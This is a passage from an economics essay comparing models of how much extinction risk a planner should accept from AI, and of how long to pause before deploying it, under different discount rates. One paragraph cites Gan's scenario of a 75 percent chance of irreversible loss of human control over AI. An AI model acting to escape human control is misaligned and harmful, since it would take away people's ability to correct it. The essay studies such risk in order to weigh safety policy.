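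When utility is bounded, a lower ρ only makes the planner more cautious. For γ = 1.5, the acceptable chance of extinction in Growiec and Prettner's model falls from 3.3 percent when ρ is 5 percent to 0.08 percent when ρ is 0.2 percent. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the planner would accept certain extinction in 50 years when ρ is 5 percent, but only a 68 percent chance of it when ρ is 3 percent, 19 percent when ρ is 1 percent and 5 percent when ρ is 0.2 percent. An economist who uses a market-based rate and a philosopher who uses a near-zero one would disagree about most AI systems whose dangers were likely to appear 50 years after deployment.

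### Danger that grows with the economy

Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard rate, h, that rises with consumption. Rapid growth might bring pollution that nobody understands in time, new weapons, or a loss of human purpose in an automated world, and an AI with fixed goals might do nothing about these dangers. In one version, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. In the other, it approaches a ceiling.

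They call a higher ρ "a double-edged sword". It reduces the weight on the years when the hazard has become high, which favours AI, but also on the years when people are richest, which counts against AI. In their results the first effect is stronger. The next table shows the highest annual hazard the planner would accept for 30 percent growth. The published rows give the ceiling in the second version, and the other rows assume a constant hazard and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption. The two sets of rows are comparable because the published hazard starts at about 90 percent of its ceiling and soon reaches it.

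| Curvature | Calculation | ρ = 5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | Published | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.41% |
| γ = 1 | Year of life worth 6 | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.48% |
| γ = 1.5 | Published | 0.015% | 0.009% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| γ = 1.5 | Year of life worth 6 | 0.90% | 0.54% | 0.13% | 0.009% |

The acceptable hazard falls as ρ falls in every row, even with logarithmic utility. A permanent hazard eventually ends in extinction, so it cuts off the distant future that a patient planner values most. With γ = 1.5 and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption, a planner with a ρ of 3 percent would accept a hazard under which humanity survives about 185 more years on average, while a planner with a ρ of 0.2 percent would require about 11,000 years.

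Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with γ = 1.5 would never deploy AI when the hazard has no upper limit. This is slightly too strong, because AI without any risk would be better than no AI, so the planner must accept some small risk. On their assumptions, at a ρ of 3 percent, the planner would accept a hazard that starts at about 0.004 percent a year. For logarithmic utility and 5 percent growth, solving the equation directly gives a higher tolerance at a ρ of 3 percent than at 1 percent, as in the other cases. Their results seem to show tolerance dropping to zero at 3 percent because their numerical method did not find a solution there.

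### When standing still is dangerous

All these calculations compare AI with a future in which humanity is otherwise safe. To see what changes if it is not, suppose that AI multiplies flow utility by k and changes the annual hazard from h₀ to h₁. If utility and hazards then stay constant, the future with AI is worth

k · (ρ + h₀)/(ρ + h₁)

times the future without it. As ρ approaches zero, the ratio approaches k·h₀/h₁, so a patient planner cares mainly about which world is safer. If AI makes life 10 percent better but doubles a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the ratio is 1.07 at a ρ of 3 percent and 0.73 at 0.1 percent. If AI halves the hazard instead, the ratios are 1.12 and 1.47.

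Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this idea to technological progress as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Some levels are dangerous, for instance because people know how to engineer viruses but not how to detect new diseases quickly. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is cumulative risk, the total area under a graph of the hazard rate over time. They rewrite that area as a sum over levels of technology:

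X = ∫ h(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. If humanity takes 100 years to cross a stage with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance of survival is 78 percent.

Faster progress may raise the hazard next year but still make long-run survival more likely, because humanity would have passed through the same dangerous levels of technology anyway. Stopping at any level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

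This argument requires the hazard to eventually fall towards zero fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. If advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is inevitable, so a temporary acceleration cannot change the chance of surviving forever and may only make the catastrophe happen sooner.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of the work, one commenter objects that stagnation might be better if the danger is low today and a high peak lies ahead. The answer depends on ρ. Suppose that the hazard at today's level of technology is 0.1 percent a year and that humanity could reach permanent safety through a short, dangerous period with a 61 percent chance of survival. Ignoring any change in wealth, the two options have these values:

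| ρ | Stay at today's technology, in years of present utility | Go through the dangerous period, in years of present utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 20 |
| 1% | 91 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 607 |
| 0.01% | 909 | 6,065 |

The planners with market-based rates prefer the status quo, while the patient ones accept a 39 percent risk of extinction. Planners switch from accepting the risk to preferring the status quo at a ρ of about 0.15 percent, or one and a half times today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If today's hazard were only 0.01 percent a year, the threshold would be about 0.015 percent, and the planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent would also prefer the status quo.

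So the size of the background risk matters a great deal, and the two papers differ on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use about 0.1 percent a year, following Stern. Growiec and Prettner put humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone at a few hundred thousand years or more, and suggest that nuclear and biological weapons shorten it by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. That implies an extinction risk of roughly 0.003 to 0.03 percent a year. They also think that AI without safety guarantees would reduce humanity's expected lifespan to decades, in which case even a patient planner would have little reason to use it to escape other dangers.

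### How patience affects spending on safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model, the hazard also depends on policy. Technology makes a level of consumption A possible, and society consumes a fraction x of it, giving up the rest by banning risky production methods or paying for protections such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

h = h̄ · A^α · x^β

where h̄ sets the general level of danger, α measures how much better technology adds to it, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it. Once safety spending is worthwhile, the planner increases it until giving up another 1 percent of consumption costs as much as the reduction in risk is worth. This gives

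h = C^(1−γ) / (β · V)

where C is consumption and V is the expected value of civilisation's future. When γ is above 1, richer people accept a lower hazard because they lose less by giving up consumption. A lower ρ raises V, so the planner also accepts a lower hazard when the future counts for more.

The hazard rises early on, while the planner consumes everything that technology allows, and falls later, when the planner spends on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the hazard falls, but too slowly for cumulative risk to be finite.

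The simulation starts in 1949 and uses a ρ of 2 percent, a γ of 1.5 and technology growth of 2 percent a year. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's probability of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that probability by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would avoid the risk it would have faced during those years.

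That is a small gain for an impatient planner. It is larger for a planner with ρ near zero, who judges policies almost entirely by the chance of long-run survival when utility is bounded. At ρ of 0.1 percent, a safe future is worth 1,000 years, so raising the chance of reaching it by 0.7 percentage points is worth 7 years. Slowing all technological progress would lose that benefit, so the usual link between patience and caution about growth does not hold here.

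The leap raises today's hazard from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and makes the hazard peak sooner, while most of the reduction in risk comes later, so an impatient planner may not see it as a gain in safety. A rough calculation from the simulated hazards suggests that, on survival alone, the leap is worthwhile only if ρ is below about half a percent. The planner in the simulation has a ρ of 2 percent but still wants the leap because it would also make everyone richer. In this model, patient and impatient planners can both favour faster technology, for different reasons.

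Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that wealth and patience both lead to more spending on safety, and that raising the level of technology, A, by some proportion can eventually have an effect similar to lowering ρ by the same proportion. However, patience has the larger effect at the values in their simulation. Once society is rich and spends heavily on safety, halving ρ cuts the hazard by 43 percent, while doubling A cuts it by 13 percent, so A would have to rise 16-fold to match halving ρ. The two effects would be equal only if γ were 3.

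Lowering the planner's ρ from 2 to 0.1 percent, with the simulation's other assumptions unchanged, would reduce today's hazard to roughly 0.016 percent and raise the probability of long-run survival from 65 to about 96 percent. This planner would achieve that by consuming less than 40 percent of what technology allows. Speed matters most to a patient person when someone less patient sets safety policy. Under the patient planner, a ten-year leap would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the probability of survival, because there would be much less danger to escape.

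In the model, a patient planner therefore wants technology to be invented quickly but adopts less of it at each stage. In the long run, a planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent would consume about a quarter as much as one with a ρ of 3 percent at the same level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that with some other hazard functions, a low enough ρ would lead the planner to stop consumption growth, even though faster technological progress would still reduce cumulative risk.

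### Speeding up only some technologies

The argument for speed is about accelerating everything that affects the hazard, including vaccines, monitoring and the willingness to pay for them, so it does not show that accelerating AI alone would make humanity safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology can speed up but safety improves on a fixed schedule, so it falls behind if technology moves too fast. If technology grows as the square root of time, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of survival. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

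Safety rules that take years to negotiate could create this problem for AI, as could a government that does not respond to danger as the model's planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result. Their case for faster growth is also a case for strict regulation, because growth helps largely by making people willing to pay for safety.

### Risk from the act of advancing

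The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. Training a more capable AI might be risky because nobody knows how it will behave, while continuing to use an existing one might be fairly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "state risk" for the danger of being at a given level of technology and "transition risk" for the danger of moving to a new one. They represent transition risk by making the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress and ζ (zeta) measures how steeply the hazard rises with that speed.

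Doubling the speed halves the time to cross a given range of technology, but multiplies the annual hazard by 2^ζ. Without any change in policy, cumulative risk over that range is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed does not change this risk. This happens when each new technology carries the same risk whether it comes early or late, and Jones's model of how long to run an AI has this property. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative risk. This could happen if running several dangerous experiments at once overwhelmed the people checking them.

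The planner may respond to faster progress by spending more on safety. Once such spending has begun, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is above 1 whenever γ is. But this result assumes that safety measures protect against many dangers at once. For example, testing wastewater for new viruses may help however many laboratories are working on viruses, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Before safety spending begins, which is about 25 years away in their main simulation, the threshold is 1.

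When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed lies between stopping and racing ahead. Let s be speed relative to today, a the annual state risk and b the annual transition risk at today's speed. If ζ is 2, cumulative risk over a fixed range of technology is proportional to a/s + b·s, which is lowest when

s = √(a/b)

If state risk is 0.1 percent a year and transition risk is 1 percent, the safest speed is about a third of today's. If the two figures are reversed, it is about three times today's. The formula does not contain ρ. Two planners who care only about long-run survival could therefore disagree about whether to slow down or speed up because they disagree about which risk is larger.

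The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) centres on this balance. It concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive and could easily be high, and that below this rate, faster progress brings both more consumption and less cumulative risk. A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), an article in the business newsletter 2PM, adds that the safest rate is positive as long as there is any state risk. That rate could still be much lower than today's. 2PM goes further and argues that danger "is outrun", but this does not follow if most of the danger comes from progress itself.

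*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) suggests why slowing down could help even when transition risk does not rise with speed. It models a leading AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable models and safety research. Slowing down adds months of risk from existing models, and the risk of each advance stays the same unless the company learns how to make it safer. Safety research is worth more before a dangerous advance than after it, because what the company learns protects both that advance and every later model.

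Gan's numerical scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. If the company first concentrates on safety research and then follows the same development path up to a year later, that chance can fall to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

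If losing control is as bad as extinction and humanity is otherwise safe, that reduction is worth 22 years of present utility at a ρ of 3 percent and 670 years at 0.1 percent. A planner using either rate would probably accept the delay. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and if the effect is very small, the delay mostly prolongs the danger from existing models.

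## How long to wait before deployment

Gan's scenario suggests that the benefits of delaying a dangerous advance can far exceed the losses, but at some point another year of safety work no longer justifies the wait. A higher ρ can make that point come earlier or later.

### The launch condition

Suppose that flow utility is u₀ before launch and u₁ after it, if all goes well. The yearly hazard is m₀ before launch and m₁ afterwards. If the planner cares only about people alive today, these hazards are their chances of dying each year. If the planner cares about civilisation as a whole, they are the chances of extinction. Launching after τ years carries a one-time risk δ(τ), which falls as safety work continues. Expected welfare is then

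V(τ) = ∫ u₀ · e^(−(ρ+m₀)t) dt, from 0 to τ, + e^(−(ρ+m₀)τ) · (1 − δ(τ)) · u₁/(ρ + m₁)

The integral is the value of life before launch. The rest is the value of a successful future with AI, u₁/(ρ + m₁), reduced by the delay, by the chance of not surviving until launch and by the risk of the launch itself. Differentiating with respect to τ, setting the result to zero and dividing by the value of a successful future gives the launch condition:

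−δ′(τ) = ρ[(1 − δ) − u₀/u₁] + m₀(1 − δ) − m₁(u₀/u₁)

The left-hand side is the risk that one more year of safety work removes. The right-hand side is the net loss from waiting that year, as a share of the value of a successful future. Waiting reduces the value of the launch at the rate ρ + m₀, but people still enjoy a year of ordinary life, which the terms containing u₀/u₁ account for. The planner waits while the left-hand side is larger and launches when the two are equal.

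On the right-hand side, ρ multiplies (1 − δ) − u₀/u₁. This factor is positive if (1 − δ)u₁ exceeds u₀, meaning that the first year after launch is better on average than another year of waiting, even allowing for the chance that everyone is dead. Waiting then delays a gain, so a more impatient planner launches sooner. If the first year after launch is worse on average, launching sacrifices immediate welfare for later benefits, so a more impatient planner waits longer.

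A higher ρ therefore brings the launch forward only if u₁/u₀ is greater than 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the risk at the planned launch date. In Ord's proof, the same threshold determines whether to deploy now or never.

### When AI makes life twice as good

Suppose that AI would double flow utility, that humanity faces no other danger, and that launching today carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. Safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so the risk is 9 percent after one year and 8.1 percent after two.

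At a ρ of 3 percent, the planner launches immediately. Waiting would at first reduce the risk by about 1.05 percentage points a year, but the loss from delay would be 0.03 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 1.2 points a year. At a ρ of 0.1 percent, that loss is only 0.04 points a year, so the planner waits 29 years, until the risk has fallen to about 0.5 percent.

When the risk falls at a constant proportional rate σ (sigma), the launch condition has a simple solution. Writing k for u₁/u₀, the planner launches as soon as the risk is no higher than

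[ρ + m₀ − (ρ + m₁)/k] / (σ + ρ + m₀)

A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to a σ of 0.105. The table gives the optimal delay in years for this example and for slower and faster safety progress.

| Fall in risk each year | ρ = 3% | ρ = 2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 29 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 7.1 |

In this example, patient planners wait longer than impatient ones, as is usually expected. Their waiting times differ most when safety progress is slow. If researchers can halve the risk every year, even the impatient planner waits two years, and the patient one deploys after seven.

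Each planner would lose a lot of utility by following the other's schedule. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent would lose about 162 of 1,962 years of present utility by launching at once instead of after 29 years. The planner with a ρ of 3 percent would lose about 13 of 60 years by waiting 29 years.

Other dangers shorten the patient planner's wait. If civilisation faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and AI would end that danger, the 29-year delay falls to 19 years. If that chance is 1 percent a year, the delay falls to one year.

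A more patient planner instead waits less if AI protects civilisation without improving daily life. Suppose k is 1 and AI would end a background risk of 1 percent a year. If the launch risk again starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent waits 1.4 years and the one with a ρ of 3 percent waits 3.6 years. All the benefit of this AI comes from later years that people would otherwise lose, and a patient planner values those years more.

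### Delays of millions of years

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom showed that a planner who doesn't discount could accept very long delays in technological development if they made existential catastrophe less likely. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so such a delay would take less than 1 percent of that time.

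Even a near-zero ρ overturns this result. Suppose the future after launch is so good that life before it hardly counts, and that a delay would raise the chance of success from 90 to 91 percent. The longest delay worth accepting is 11 years if ρ is 0.1 percent, 13 months if it is 1 percent and about four months if it is 3 percent. A wait of 10 million years would be justified only if ρ were about a ten-millionth of a percent or lower. The delay that Stern's 0.1 percent supports is therefore much closer to the one implied by a market-based rate than to the one implied by a rate of zero.

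Background risk limits the wait in the same way, even for a planner with a ρ of exactly zero. Bostrom describes a minimal model published by Damon Binder in 2021, which weighs the accumulating danger of waiting against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. The only aim is to maximise the probability that humanity reaches a safe and flourishing future. That makes both ρ and u₀/u₁ zero, and the launch condition becomes

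−δ′(τ)/(1 − δ) = m₀

The planner should launch once the proportional growth rate of the chance of success is no higher than the background hazard rate. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the planner should launch when the launch risk reaches 0.9 percent. Since time preference acts like extra background risk, a ρ of 1 percent raises the acceptable launch risk from 0.9 to 9 percent, and a ρ of 3 percent raises it to 23 percent.

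Governments can be willing to accept more risk from AI than is best for humanity as a whole. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction, perhaps in a war that humanity would survive, would launch AI once the risk fell to 8.7 percent, even if it had no pure time preference. If safety research lowered the risk from 12 to 5 percent, this government would launch, although a planner acting for everyone should still wait. Better safety techniques could therefore increase the danger if they reached such a government too soon.

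### Pausing before a temporary deployment

Houlden adds a pause to Jones's model of how long to run an AI. The economy grows at 30 percent a year while the AI runs and 2 percent a year when it doesn't, but running it carries a hazard of 1 percent a year. Each year of pausing before the AI starts lowers this hazard by about a tenth. The planner chooses how long to pause and how long to run the AI.

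In August 2025, Houlden added a note to the post saying its table of optimal pauses contained an error. The code had found pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones, but not always the best overall. New code found worthwhile pauses where the original had found none. The figures below come from solving the model again across all possible pauses, assuming a constant population and that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption.

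| Curvature | Pause at ρ = 3% | Pause at ρ = 1% | Pause at ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 12 years | 31 years | 77 years |
| γ = 2 | 9 years | 24 years | 53 years |

A lower ρ lengthens the pause for both values of γ. It reduces the loss from postponing growth and raises the value of the future that the AI would endanger. With γ = 2, the planner with a ρ of 3 percent runs the AI for about five years after the pause, at a total extinction risk of 2.2 percent. The planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent runs it for almost nine years, but at a total risk of only 0.04 percent.

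These pauses are long partly because the hazard stops falling once the AI is running, so the planner has to finish all the safety work beforehand. If researchers could keep improving a system in use, the planner could start sooner. Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research. Without that research, a pause would only postpone the growth.

### If only people alive today count

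The planners above care about later generations, while Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive today. It assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, it assumes medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

Suppose people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have 1,400 if it were launched and didn't kill them. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If life would also become twice as good, the limit is 98.6 percent. These limits are so high because the assumed gain in lifespan is huge. If AI added only 20 years, with no improvement in quality, the limit would be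 33 percent.

The limit also depends on ρ, because most of the extra years are centuries away. It is 97 percent when ρ is zero, 93 percent when ρ is 0.1 percent, 69 percent when it is 1 percent and 44 percent when it is 3 percent. The model contains no later generations, so ρ here is individuals' own rate, ρᵢ, and the usual ethical case for a near-zero rate has little bearing on it.

In the model, the optimal delay is longer when waiting makes the launch safer. Bostrom calculates optimal delays for starting risks from 1 to 99 percent, different rates of safety progress, and discount rates (ρ) of zero, 1.5, 3 and 5 percent. The table gives some of these delays in years. When life after launch is twice as good, the published results begin at a ρ of 1.5 percent, and the table's figures for a ρ of zero come from the same formula.

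| Life after launch | Starting risk | Fall in risk each year | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 50% | 1% | 0 | 3.0 | 29.1 | 55.7 |
| As good as now | 50% | 10% | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| As good as now | 50% | 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Twice as good | 80% | 1% | 12.9 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Twice as good | 50% | 10% | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
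| Twice as good | 50% | 50% | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Without discounting, most delays are short. Even a coin-flip chance of universal death justifies waiting only nine years when the risk falls by a tenth each year, because 2.5 percent of people die during each year of delay. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the planner takes the coin flip at once, since waiting would save fewer lives than it cost. Very fast progress also leads to an early launch, because the work is soon finished. The longest waits come in between, and only when the starting risk is very high. (For a starting risk of 95 percent falling by 1 percent a year, the published table without discounting gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

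If life after launch is no better than life now, a higher ρ always lengthens the delay. Launching risks years that people would enjoy soon in exchange for years that are mostly far away. A more impatient planner therefore waits longer, though most people would expect impatience to shorten the wait.

Some delays are so long that they amount to refusing to deploy. With a ρ of 3 percent, a starting risk of 95 percent and safety progress of 0.1 percent a year, the planner waits 784 years. The model gives people the same chance of dying at every age, so in the model about 25 of today's 8 billion people would live to see the launch, although in reality nobody would.

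### When the effect of impatience reverses

If life after launch would be much better than life now, impatience can hasten the launch instead, because, as Bostrom notes, an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin. In the table, take the case where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Raising ρ from zero to 3 percent lengthens the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years if life after launch is no better, but shortens it from 9.2 to 6.7 years if life is twice as good.

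For a risk that falls at a constant rate, the launch condition gives the exact point at which the effect changes direction:

u₁/u₀ = 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/σ

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year and life after launch would be 23 percent better, the planner waits 9.3 years whatever the pure rate of time preference, ρ. A higher ρ hastens the launch if the improvement is larger than 23 percent and delays it if the improvement is smaller. This threshold drops to 3.5 percent if the risk halves every year. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, life after launch would have to be 3.4 times as good to reach the threshold.

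The required improvement is larger when safety progress is slow because the planner launches at a much higher risk. At the reversal point for progress of 1 percent a year, that risk is 71 percent, so life for the survivors has to be 3.4 times as good for the first year after launch to be as good, on average, as another year of waiting. This is why a higher ρ lengthens one of the delays for a doubled quality of life and shortens the other two.

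The quality of life after launch affects the optimal delay much more when the planner is impatient. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, making life ten times better shortens the delay from 11.3 to 4.1 years at a ρ of 3 percent, but only from 9.4 to 9.1 years at a ρ of zero. A patient planner already gains so much from the extra centuries of life that improving its quality hardly changes the launch date.

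But Bostrom shows that, however good life would become, neither planner should launch while the risk exceeds (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + σ). For safety progress of 10 percent a year, that limit is 19 percent at a ρ of zero and 34 percent at a ρ of 3 percent. A better future is also a greater loss if the launch goes wrong, so it strengthens the case for safety work as well as for speed.

### Old and young people

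For many individuals, age affects the best launch date more than impatience does. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life, someone who expects to live another 10 years would want to launch after about four months. Someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years. Raising ρ from zero to 3 percent changes the average person's delay by only two years.

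Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. If years beyond about 70 add little to an already complete life, as some people think, then the young have the most to lose and the best date is considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that long life seems unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI could prevent.

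A preference for certainty also lengthens the wait. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom allows for this by using estimates from health economics to give extra years less value as a life gets longer. The optimal delay then rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years if life is twice as good after launch, ρ is 3 percent, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The planner launches when the risk has fallen to about 21 percent.

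### Pausing just before deployment

So far, safety work has made steady progress whether or not the dangerous system exists. Bostrom expects much faster progress just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system, look for ways it might fail, and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

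In one scenario, AGI is ready now and the risk of deploying it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The calculation assumes a ρ of 3 percent, a life twice as good after deployment, and the same allowance for a preference for certainty. If the starting risk is 5 percent, the best pause is about four months. For starting risks of 20 or 50 percent it is 1.3 years, and for 80 percent or more it is 6.3 years. Each pause ends just as safety progress slows, which makes its length less sensitive to ρ.

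If AGI is still some years away, the planner may also want it sooner. In another scenario, AGI would normally arrive in 10 years, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. If the risk starts at 20 percent and the planner can speed up development without limit, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. Deployment then comes 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. If the risk starts at 99 percent, the best plan is to deploy about nine months after the normal arrival date. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the planner should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

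The advice to keep the pause short depends on counting only people alive today. The next table shows the best pause in years when AGI is ready now, the starting risk is 20 percent and life becomes twice as good. It leaves out the preference for certainty to keep the comparison simple. The planner who counts all generations assumes a constant population and no change in lifespans.

| Whose welfare counts | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% |
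|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All generations, no other danger | 1.3 | 6.1 | 67 |
| All generations, AI ends an extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 1.3 | 2.9 | 15 |

When the pure rate of time preference (ρ) is 3 percent, a planner who cares about all generations and one who cares only about people alive today largely agree on how long to wait. At 0.1 percent, the first planner waits 67 years if they see no other danger, about 50 times as long as the second. The second planner's decision depends mainly on the mortality of people alive today, which a lower ρ does not reduce. Mortality does not give the first planner the same reason to hurry, because new people replace those who die and would benefit just as much from a successful launch.

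The most patient planner in the table would also have no reason to hurry towards AGI. In Bostrom's scenario, safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year before AGI exists but only 2 percent a year in the later years of a 67-year pause, so hurrying would trade better years of safety work for worse ones. Rushing makes sense for a planner who intends to deploy soon after the initial burst of progress, either from impatience or because the people whose welfare counts are dying.

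If treatments for ageing arrived before AGI was deployed, people could wait through a longer pause with little danger of missing its benefits. With AGI ready now and a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom finds that cutting mortality before deployment to the level expected afterwards would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a ρ of 3 percent, and to 14.9 years at 1.5 percent. The choice of ρ matters more when fewer people are dying. If early forms of AGI made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, the best pause would be shorter.

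### Carrying out a pause

A planner can end a pause on the best date, but governments and companies may not. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early, push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Hardware could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly afterward. Bostrom finds it less risky for a leading company to use part of its lead for safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but a small lead leaves little time. Government bans and international agreements could last longer, but they would be harder to design and to end.

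A pause could also last forever if the people deciding are impatient in a way that is inconsistent over time. The models discount at a constant rate, so a planner who chooses a launch date today will still agree with it when the date arrives, unless new information appears. Many people discount the next few moments very heavily and later periods much less. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. A government that discounts this way might always prefer to launch next year rather than now. Even with consistent preferences, the pause could last forever if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

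Fixing the date in advance may also be unwise, since a pause can reveal how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this by assuming that the risk when AGI becomes ready has seven equally likely values, ranging from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner can launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

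Testing lengthens the average wait in some scenarios and shortens it in others. If AGI is ready now and the risk falls by 5 percent a year in the five-year phase, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year instead, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected utility improves by about 3 to 4 percent in both cases, because the planner no longer has to hold back safe systems for as long as dangerous ones.

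## Adoption pace when the danger is still unknown

Bostrom's tests measure a system's danger before anyone deploys it. Some harms come to light through such tests or with time, but others appear only once many people use AI. In the models below, the planner does not know whether AI is harmful, unlike a planner who waits for a known risk to fall, and has to decide how widely to use AI while finding out.

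Evidence is valuable if it might change a later decision. The losses it prevents lie in the future, so a lower pure rate of time preference, ρ, makes evidence more valuable. Whether that favours waiting or early adoption depends on where the evidence comes from.

### Evidence that arrives with time

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of sector-by-sector adoption, the new technology improves faster than the old one. If it is dangerous, a disaster eventually reveals this, and from then on every sector still using it suffers damage each year. The timing of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so society learns nothing about the danger by adopting it.

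Take a sector's yearly output with the new technology as 1. Let q be its output with the old one and D the yearly damage after a disaster, with D above 1 so that the sector would switch back if it could. The sector should adopt when

1 − q > p·λ·η · [q/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)/(ρ − g_N)]

Here p is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The two technologies improve at rates g_O and g_N. The left-hand side is this year's gain from adopting, which does not depend on ρ. The right-hand side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology forever. Acemoglu and Lensman do not report how adoption responds to ρ, but the formula implies that a more patient planner adopts later, because both terms in the brackets grow as ρ falls.

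Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, a λ of 5 percent and an η of one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 40 years without a disaster, the probability of danger has fallen to about 3 percent. At that point, if AI improves at 2.6 percent a year and the old technology at 2 percent, adopting AI for one more year gains 0.21 years of output. In a sector where damage would be three times output, the expected loss is 0.15 years of output at a ρ of 4 percent, so the planner adopts. At a ρ of 3 percent the expected loss is 0.47 years, so the more patient planner waits.

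The table shows when every sector has adopted, from solving the same equations at other values of ρ.

| ρ | Years to full adoption if AI improves at 2.6% a year | Years to full adoption if AI improves at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
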